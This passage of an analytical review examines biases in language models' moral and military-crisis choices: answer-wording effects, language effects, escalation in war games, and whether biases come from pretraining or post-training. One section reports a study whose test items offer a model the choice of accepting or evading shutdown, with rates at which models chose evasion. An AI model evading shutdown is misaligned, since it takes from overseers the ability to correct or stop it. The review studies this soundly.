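Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in their second study, which had 474 new participants. Unlike people, the models tended to answer "no" whichever decision "no" stood for. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception.

An example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* shows the difference between preferring inaction and preferring the word "no". You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The choice can be worded as "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Someone who prefers inaction answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, and stays on the call both times. Someone who prefers the word "no" answers "no" to both, and so stays on the call under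 the first wording but leaves it under the second.

The preference for "no" may well be specific to language models, because people answering the same dilemmas did not have it. Whether it favors escalation in a crisis depends on the wording of the question.

### How phrasing could start or prevent a war

Suppose that a government's warships face a hostile fleet, and a model has to advise on their orders.

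| Without a new order | Question | Doing nothing means | Answering "no" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships hold fire | Should they open fire? | Restraint | Restraint |
| Ships hold fire | Should they keep holding fire? | Restraint | Force |
| Ships fire at noon | Should we call off the attack? | Force | Force |
| Ships fire at noon | Should the attack go ahead? | Force | Restraint |

A model with both tendencies would look dovish in the first row and hawkish in the third. In the other two rows, the tendencies would work against each other. The third row is plausible, because under an ultimatum with a deadline or a plan for automatic retaliation, doing nothing leads to force.

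Asking the question both ways can separate the effect of the word from the model's preference between force and restraint. Let *f*(yes) be the share of answers that choose force when "yes" means force, and *f*(no) the share when "no" means force. Then

preference for force = (f(yes) + f(no)) / 2

pull towards "yes" = f(yes) − f(no)

In an invented example, a model answers "yes" to "Should they open fire?" 20% of the time and "no" to "Should they keep holding fire?" 70% of the time. Across the two questions it chooses force 45% of the time on average, but it does so 50 percentage points more often when that means answering "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would think the model much more restrained than would a researcher who asked only the second. If people chose force 45% of the time with either question, the model would be, on average, neither more nor less hawkish than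 they are.

This average does not remove the preference for inaction, because in both questions the ships hold fire unless someone orders otherwise. The experimenter would also have to reverse the default, so that the ships fire unless someone orders them not to. Most of the crisis experiments have not done this. Chupilkin's twenty models, for example, rated their willingness to order a war that would not otherwise happen, so a preference for inaction could account for part of their restraint. That preference would not protect against a war that was already under way or scheduled to start.

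### Inaction and answer formats in later tests

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, reversed the default in 218 moral dilemmas. In one, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend waits for permission, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second.

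Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" twice in 6% of dilemmas, the lowest share of any model tested. The highest was 55%, for Gemma 3 12B, the smaller of the two Gemma models. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" twice in 23% of dilemmas, so it more often favoured intervening, whatever the intervention would achieve. In a crisis, such a model might order an unplanned attack and cancel a planned one.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models and no people. They had picked dilemmas on which five simulated moral philosophers disagreed, and this raised the rates at which the models answered "no" to both questions. On average, the models did so in about 30% of the chosen dilemmas, against about 17% in a random sample of all the usable ones. In both questions about the deer, "no" also means doing nothing, so the test cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no".

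The preference for "no" also appears outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey asks and found that they leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even switching between neutral labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could change a model's judgment.

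Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the components of yes-no bias in ten newer models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. He varied the order of the answers, their labels, and whether the question asked about approving or opposing a course of action. He measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1, where the two ends are the largest possible effects in opposite directions.

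Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest overall pull, −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from a tendency to choose the word "no" and −0.21 from a tendency to choose the answer printed last, which is "no" in the usual order. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no pull in the ordinary yes/no test. When the answers had labels such as A and B, it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42. This tendency would favour force if an official asked whether to strike and restraint if the official asked whether to hold back.

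These pulls were largest when a model was nearly undecided and vanished when it had a firm view. Crisis simulations may be especially exposed to these pulls because they usually give both sides of the decision some merit. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. The models committed to a course in 97.5% of these answers, and whenever both classifiers found a commitment, they agreed on what it was. Crisis experiments could use the same method to avoid the influence of the answer format. Huang did not test people, so the comparison with humans still rests on the study by Cheung and colleagues, which used older models.

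### The same crisis in French and Turkish

Payne gave his five models the border dispute in French as well as English. He highlights that the models chose the most forceful option in 6.4% of the French loss versions and never in the English ones.

| Border dispute | Negotiate | Match | Escalate | Match or escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, loss version | 31 | 92 | 0 | 75% |
| French, loss version | 31 | 86 | 8 | 75% |
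| English, gain version | 79 | 38 | 0 | 32% |
| French, gain version | 48 | 68 | 4 | 60% |

The 6.4% is only eight answers, and the counts pool all five models, so a single model could have given all eight. Language made a much larger difference in the gain version, where the models sent forces 60% of the time in French, nearly twice as often as in English. In the loss version, this share was almost the same in both languages, so whether the models faced a gain or a loss affected their choices less in French than in English.

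Payne suggests that French terms, or the culture behind French training text, make escalation seem a more acceptable policy. The translation could also have made an option sound milder or the provocation sound worse. Several independent translations would help rule this out. Payne had no human participants, so it is unknown whether French readers of his scenario would also have chosen force more often than English readers.

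In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (June 2026) had six models negotiate over an invented maritime dispute based on the one between Greece and Turkey. They played ten five-round games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o scored every public statement for coercive language, from 0 (cooperative) to 1 (highly coercive).

| Model | Role modelled on | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Greece | 0.65 | 0.77 |
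| GPT-4o | Turkey | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | France and the EU | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Russia | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | An international council | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Llama's statements became more threatening in Turkish, while Gemini's became much less so. The average across the six models fell from 0.63 to 0.56, so Turkish did not make the models more coercive overall. Gemini did not move from its stated demands in any of the Turkish games, despite its milder language.

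Mehmetcik made 12 comparisons, two for each model, and reports that the changes in coercive language for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.0042, the next below about 0.0045 and the third below 0.005. Llama's published p-value of 0.002 passes. Gemini's, 0.005, could pass only if the unrounded value were slightly lower, and DeepSeek's, 0.006, fails.

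Each model kept the same role throughout, so Llama's change might reflect how Turkish texts portray Greece. Each model also received the others' statements and could have changed its tone in response. Mehmetcik did not compare the models with human negotiators, who might also use a different diplomatic register in Turkish. His scores measure what the models said, and a player can threaten more without being more willing to fight.

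In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5.5 played the part modelled on Turkey and became much more coercive in Turkish. Mehmetcik attributes GPT-4o's steadiness to improvements that OpenAI made between the two models, but GPT-4o is the older model. The earlier version also used a single long game in each language, so the difference in results may be due more to the study's design than to the models.

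### Rewording a crisis briefing

In an earlier paper, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked how much a model's advice varies when nothing important has changed. They used the Taiwan crisis scenario that Lamparth and colleagues had given to experts, but let five models write their recommendations in free text.

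Shrivastava and colleagues measured inconsistency by taking 20 responses to the same briefing, comparing every pair with software that rates similarity of meaning, and averaging one minus the similarity. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning, and all five models scored above 0.25 when given identical briefings.

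That variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers set the temperature to zero and gave four OpenAI models 20 versions of the briefing with the same meaning. The advice still varied, but only about as much as it did for a single briefing at a temperature of 0.2. GPT-4's advice varied less than that. At the default temperature of 1, every model's advice varied more on a single briefing than it did across all the rewordings at zero. The paper's abstract suggests that rewording has a larger effect than these results support.

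Changing the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised had a larger effect, comparable for most of the models to that of sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. Shrivastava and colleagues assumed that the advice should stay the same under these changes too, but a sensible adviser might recommend different things to different countries.

Responses can be inconsistent without differing in how much force they recommend. One pair of GPT-4 responses had a high inconsistency score of 0.73, though both were fairly restrained. One recommended talks through the United Nations and the withdrawal of a damaged destroyer, and the other recommended a Security Council session, a hotline and non-lethal means of defence. Replacing the countries' names with colours could therefore make every recommendation milder while leaving inconsistency unchanged. The study also had no human control, and two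 officials given this briefing would surely write different memos.

### Noise, a lean towards force and sensitivity to cues

A model can choose force where an impartial observer would not because of noise, a lean or sensitivity to cues. Noise is variation between answers to the same prompt. A lean is a shift towards force that persists across wordings and situations. Sensitivity to cues means that irrelevant details change the choice, some towards force and others away from it. The table shows how often three invented models choose force in two crises. An impartial observer would never use force in the first crisis and would always use it in the second.

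| | Restraint is right, wording 1 | Restraint is right, wording 2 | Force is right, wording 1 | Force is right, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Lean towards force | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity to cues | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% |

When restraint is right, all three models escalate 10% of the time on average. Random errors can only add force in that crisis, so the noisy model looks the same as the one that leans toward force. In the second crisis, where force is right, the noisy model wrongly holds back 10% of the time on average, and the leaning model does so less often. An experimenter who tests only crises that call for restraint will therefore tend to mistake noise for a hawkish bias.

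Noise can still be dangerous. A model with a 5% chance of ordering a needless strike in each crisis has a 64% chance of ordering at least one in 20 independent crises. More careful sampling or a second opinion might reduce that risk, but a consistent lean would remain even with both.

Models have a machine-specific tendency towards escalation only if they lean that way consistently and people given the same tasks do not. The preference for "no" looks specific to machines, but in a crisis it can favour either escalation or restraint. The sentence about an alignment test and the request for a justification also acted as cues. Models can also miss relevant cues. In the Taiwan game, describing the players as pacifists or sociopaths made no detectable difference.

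None of the experiments discussed so far has shown that language models lean towards force more than people do. The Taiwan game came closest, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o abandoned their initial restraint more often than the experts did, but it covered only one crisis and its measure of aggression is disputed. To show such a lean, researchers would have to give people and models the same crises in several wordings and languages, with force as the default in some versions and restraint in others, and find that the models chose force more often in all of them.

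## Evidence on where models get the biases and what removes them

A model can show a human bias for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the model learned loss aversion from its pretraining text, developers would have to change that text or counteract the bias later. If post-training created the bias, they could fix it by changing the post-training.

The bias could come from records of biased human behaviour, as the imitation hypothesis holds, from writing about the biases, or from post-training, where the example answers and ratings that developers use may favour a biased answer. These sources can also combine. For example, a base model might have learned how loss-averse people choose but show this pattern in its own choices only after post-training has taught it to answer questions.

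### Copying what people are said to prefer

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether models adopt preferences that a prompt attributes to people. They used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B and ran each model 100 times per condition.

In the first experiment, the prompt described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Other runs swapped the names. The models chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of runs followed the reported preference. When it was 5, following the preference halved the expected value, but 17.0% of runs still did.

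In the second experiment, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like more money. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every run that people preferred them. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, but their prompt introduced the examples by stating that people treat the two currencies differently, and people preferred Tenits in every example. Human readers might have drawn the same conclusion, but the experiment didn't include any.

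The third experiment concerned loss aversion. The models read about an invented study in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that paid $6 for a win and cost $2 to $7 for a loss. In one version, most people rejected the toss once the loss reached $4. In the other, which Yechiam and Tarabeih call gain seeking, most accepted every loss up to $6. The study had either 10,583 participants or 43. The models then made the same choices themselves, with these average values of λ:

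| Reported behaviour | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | GPT-4o, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

To get λ, Yechiam and Tarabeih divided the $6 gain by the smallest loss a model rejected and by the largest loss it accepted, and averaged the two results. Someone who accepts a $3 loss and rejects a $4 loss therefore scores

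(6/4 + 6/3) / 2 = 1.75

and someone who accepts $6 and rejects $7 scores 0.93. Those are almost exactly Qwen's averages, and they are also what the majority did in the two versions (opinion on the $3 loss was evenly split). Qwen seems to have given the majority's answer nearly every time, where a sample of people would have varied.

The calculation also shows that the "gain-seeking" majority had no clear bias, since accepting a toss that wins or loses $6 costs nothing on average. The experiment in effect compared a loss-averse majority with a neutral one.

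Both models copied the choices of 43 people about as closely as those of 10,583. The most telling bet had a $5 loss, and 60% of the loss-averse group rejected it although it was favourable. If people were really split evenly, a majority at least that large either way would occur by chance about one time in five among 43 people, but practically never among 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy without applying statistics. However, a model that treated the prompt as a description of a character to play would also ignore the sample size, and correctly, because the size of a study doesn't change what its typical participant did.

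### Whether papers about a bias create it

In their last experiments, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models real papers from the dispute over human loss aversion. The papers present loss aversion as a bias, so one might have expected a model that understood them to avoid it.

| Loss aversion reported in the paper | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, full text | Qwen, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (λ = 1.96) | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
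| Almost none (λ = 1.07) | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 when it was given no paper to read. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe this as a very minor loss-aversion bias, but their measure can't distinguish that from no bias. A model that accepts every favourable bet and rejects every unfavourable one scores 1.10 if it rejects the fair bet and 0.93 if it accepts it, so any average between those scores is consistent with no bias.

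They suggest that papers on bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies, but the experiment doesn't show this because the prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information in the paper. A person who applied a λ of 1.96 would risk up to $3.06 to win $6, so they would accept the $3 loss and reject the $4 loss. They would score 1.75 on this measure, close to GPT-4o's 1.79, so GPT-4o may simply have followed the instruction. The runs without a paper had no such instruction, so the comparison can't separate the paper's effect from the instruction's. A fairer test would supply the paper as background and ask the model for its own best decision.

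Qwen's results suggest that the form of the text matters. Its λ nearly doubled when the prompt listed what people had chosen, bet by bet, but differed by only 0.12 between the two abstracts. Copying a listed choice is easier than working out which bets someone with a λ of 1.96 would reject.

A prompt also differs from training in that it affects one conversation, whereas training changes the model's weights for every later one. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included many accounts of people weighing losses about twice as heavily as gains. Yet GPT-4o was not loss averse without a paper in its prompt, so either those accounts had little effect or later training removed it. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) supports this. It reports high loss aversion in GPT-3.5, less in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none in GPT-4.1, which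 may even have favoured losing bets. Accounts of human loss aversion were still available as training text for the later models, although OpenAI changed much else between them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a self-fulfilling effect for a different kind of behaviour. They asked whether text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model misbehave. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. For one version, they filtered out most of this text. For two others, they added documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each test question offered a good and a bad action, such as accepting or evading a shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad one.

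| Training text | Questions covered by the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Training on descriptions of behaviour can therefore change how a model behaves. Adding bad examples had a small effect, which did not extend to questions the documents hadn't covered. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, some of which survived post-training. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

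This result doesn't apply directly to papers on human bias. The test questions told the models that they were AI assistants, and the documents described AI assistants, whereas a paper on loss aversion describes people. Such papers might have little effect on a model that answers as itself and more on one that plays a president in a crisis.

Training can make a model act on a first-person description of itself. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description that included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put it in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which never saw the description, to answer as the first would. The training situations were open-ended and contained no menus of gambles with stated odds. All four models they trained became more risk averse on such menus, though the two Qwen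 models changed much less than the two Gemma models. This method trains a model to answer as if the description were true of it, which ordinary training on a psychology paper does not do.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

If a bias comes from text, the base model should already have it. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested this for the certainty effect, which accounts for most of the human preference for gambling over a sure loss of $900. The models chose between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, which divides both probabilities by four. The score is how much more often a model chooses the $3,000 when it is certain. A model whose choices don't depend on certainty scores 0.

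| Model family | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 and 0.67 (two successive versions) |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The bias was stronger after post-training in every model family, although the difference for T5 was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that models absorb the bias from text and that post-training then weakens it.

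A base model can also score near zero because it doesn't treat the prompt as a choice. In another test in the same paper, base GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. When Itzhak and colleagues gave base Mistral examples of unrelated choices, such as picking a shirt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the post-trained version without examples. Base Mistral may have had the bias all along and needed only examples of the format to show it. The other base models stayed near zero even with examples.

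Post-training can also weaken biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors of earlier GPT models shrank or disappeared in ChatGPT. Because some results show post-training strengthening biases and others show it weakening them, simply comparing models before and after post-training can't settle where biases come from.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a better design. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each base model on each set three times, with different random seeds, which gave 12 models. They could then check whether a bias depended on the base model, which would suggest that it came from initial training, or on the instruction set.

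They measured 32 biases in each model and checked which models had similar profiles. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models trained on the same instructions did. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. They conclude that biases come mainly from initial training. However, even at 0.104 the groups overlapped heavily, so the base model was a weak predictor of a model's profile, though a better one than the instructions. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had trained on two sets of instructions showed the same pattern.

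Individual biases don't all follow the overall pattern. These are average scores, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depended mostly on the base model. Changing the base model shifted the score by about 0.38 on average, while changing the instruction-tuning data shifted it by about 0.04. Loss aversion depended mostly on the instruction-tuning data, which shifted the score by about 0.24, compared with less than 0.03 for the base model. Each of the six models trained on Tulu-2 was more loss averse than any of the six trained on Flan.

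Both patterns are tentative. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added numbers in each model and used a reduced version of Flan. When they tested the developers' own, fully trained versions, OLMo with Tulu-2 scored −0.02 for loss aversion instead of 0.19, and T5 with Flan scored 0.44 for the framing effect instead of 0.11. Several of the biases closest to Kahneman and Renshon's list, including the fundamental attribution error and optimism, were near zero in all four combinations, so the experiment could not show where they come from.

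Even if a bias clearly depended on the base model, that would not prove that the model had learned it from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and internal design as well as in training text. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train the same design on different text, as Tice and colleagues did.

### What post-training adds

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked bias in Olmo-3-7B through the stages of post-training. Its measure of overall bias rose from 35.8% after training on example answers to 46.2% after the next stage and 51.5% after the one after that. Most of the increase came from biases the paper calls shallow, while those it calls deep stayed close to their level in the base model.

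Sometimes a bias comes from a single training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options stayed flat until developers trained it on pairs of chat answers with one marked as better, and then jumped. A sister model built for reasoning went through the same kinds of stages but did not acquire the preference. Its pairs compared strong and weak reasoning, not better and worse conduct by an assistant. What the training data rewards therefore matters more than the technique. A preference like this could make a model look dovish in a crisis, but that would not be evidence about the text it first learned from.

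Post-training also changes how strongly models respond to a description of an attitude, as Wang, Li and Chen (2025) found in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They gave base and post-trained models a questionnaire on financial risk, with prompts that encouraged either caution or boldness. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with the bold prompt than with the cautious one, by about 10 points in the base version and 27 points in the post-trained version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 20 points to 29. With a neutral prompt, all four models had average risk tolerance. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested only post-trained models, so post-training may largely explain why those models copied preferences from the prompt.

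Post-training can also reintroduce a bias from initial training through the scores meant to correct it. In one common form of post-training, a second model called a reward model scores the answers, and developers usually build it from a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama initially favoured words about individual agency, while those built from Gemma favoured words about community. More training on human preferences narrowed the gap.

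### An experiment that could separate the sources

Combining the designs of Tice and colleagues and Itzhak and colleagues would give a proper test. An experimenter would train three versions of the same model on the same ordinary text, adding a small share of different documents to each. The first version would get stories and records in which people refuse fair exchanges and fight on when losing, with no comment on whether this is wise. The second would get papers and articles explaining that people do this and that it is an error. The third would get documents on the same subjects in which people make unbiased choices. The experimenter would test each version before and after two kinds of post-training.

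| Main source of the bias | Adding biased behaviour | Adding papers on bias | Changing the post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | Strengthens it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Descriptions of bias | Little effect | Strengthens it | Little effect |
| Post-training | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |

The tests would need new numbers and settings to rule out recall of textbook answers. They should also have the model answer both as itself and as a national leader, because it may have learned how people choose without choosing that way itself. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip. They got most of the benefit of the good examples by adding them only in the last 10% of initial training, which would make it practical to train several versions. No published experiment appears to have done this for a hawkish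 bias.

### A base model in a war game

The only comparison of base and post-trained models in a simulated conflict comes from an early study. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put copies of one model in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could choose up to three of 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, as well as send messages. The researchers tested five models, ten times in each of three scenarios. In the neutral scenario, where no attack had taken place, the results were:

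| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Mean escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4 base model | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

The percentages are shares of all actions, and those for violent actions exclude nuclear attacks. The GPT-4 base model used nuclear weapons far more than the other models. One of its justifications ended "We have it! Let's use it." This looks like evidence that human text made the model warlike and that post-training reduces this tendency.

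By the escalation score, however, the post-trained GPT-3.5 was as bad as the base model. The score gives each action between −2 points (de-escalation) and 60 (nuclear attack) and adds up each nation's points for the day. The base model launched about 20 nuclear attacks per simulation, which, averaged over eight nations and 14 days, account for about 11 of its 19 points per nation per day. GPT-3.5 launched about one, which added 0.6 points. Half of its score came from constant posturing, at only 4 points an action.

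The base model's nuclear attacks may also be mostly noise. A model choosing at random from 27 actions would pick each one 3.7% of the time, so the base model's rate of 7% could reflect only a slight preference for nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues expected less precise answers from a model without instruction training, and they call its behaviour unpredictable. Unlike the other models, it wasn't given the history of past actions, because its memory was too short, although the researchers report that changes of this kind made no significant difference. OpenAI has not published how GPT-4 differs from its base model, and no people played the game. The comparison is only a reason to test base models more carefully.

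Rivera and colleagues guess that models may lean towards escalation because they are trained on the work of international relations scholars, who write more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate. They did not test this.

### Reducing escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used the same war game to look for remedies that an official without technical training could apply. They ran the neutral scenario ten times for each change they tested, using Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model.

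| Change | Mean escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Every modified version still became more escalatory over the 14 days, but less steeply than the unchanged model. On the last day, the unchanged model averaged 11.1 points, compared with 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the instruction to reflect on de-escalation. With that instruction, the model launched no nuclear attacks, though they had been rare without it.

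Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study. But its starting score of 6.37 was lower than those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the base model, so the test was easier than they intended. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model in one scenario are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

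The temperature result is evidence about the cause of the escalation, because temperature affects only randomness. In this game, a random slip can add 60 points but can subtract only 2, so randomness raises the average even in a model with no lean towards escalation. Lowering the temperature until Mistral almost always gave its most likely answer removed nearly half of its escalation. That part was probably noise and had little to do with hawkish bias. The rest is more likely to reflect a real lean towards escalation.

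The instruction to reflect on de-escalation had the largest effect, but it also specified which kind of answer to give, so the drop in escalation shows that the model follows directions. Chupilkin's models likewise became less willing to fight when a sentence in the prompt mentioned a test of their alignment with human values. The summary of escalation research is more interesting because it added a little of the scholarly writing that Rivera and colleagues suspected as a source of the bias. Escalation fell slightly, but the summary was mostly advice on avoiding misunderstandings, so this is only weak evidence against their guess.

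### Remedies that work on people

Psychologists sometimes reduce a bias by having people consider several related choices together. Yechiam and Tarabeih tried this with GPT-4o, which had answered each coin toss separately in their earlier experiment. When it had to accept or reject all six bets at once, the reported behaviour of other people affected its answers only where the gain and the loss were equal. Refusing a bet like that out of loss aversion loses no money on average. GPT-4o no longer copied people where doing so would have lost money on average. Considering amounts together also removed most of the odd ratings of gains and losses that Marks and Vollberg found.

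Other remedies for human biases have a mixed record. Asking debating models why their opponent could win reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Telling people about a bias often fails to cure it, as with the students who had learned about the attribution error. GPT-4o likewise copied loss aversion from papers that called it a bias, but the comparison is not a fair one because the model had been instructed to rely on the paper. Discussion with others did not help people, and it seemed to make o4-mini's decisions worse.

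A remedy can work on both people and models even if the bias has a different cause in each. People who see all the bets together may notice that their answers are inconsistent. GPT-4o may have started calculating expected values because six similar bets in a row look like an arithmetic exercise. An experimenter could test this by presenting several border disputes together without stating any odds. If the model improved because it calculated, seeing the disputes together should make little difference to its choices.

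Training a bias away reveals even less about its origin. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were averse to risk and that further training could give a model whatever attitude to risk its user wanted. If developers can install almost any attitude this way, their success in removing one doesn't show that post-training had put it there. If a bias disappeared from the base model when developers left a particular kind of text out of initial training, that would be much stronger evidence that the text had caused it.

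A remedy can also overcorrect. Dhoot and colleagues wanted a model that would take a coin toss for $100 over a sure $37 but prefer a sure $39. When they tested choices close to that line, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time. Training also unintentionally made all four of their models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The war game of Elbaum and Panter could not have detected overcorrection because it did not score whether a nation achieved its aims, so a nation that surrendered on the first day would have looked like a complete success. To show that a remedy removes a hawkish bias, researchers also have to include crises in which an impartial observer would stand firm, and check that the treated model still does.
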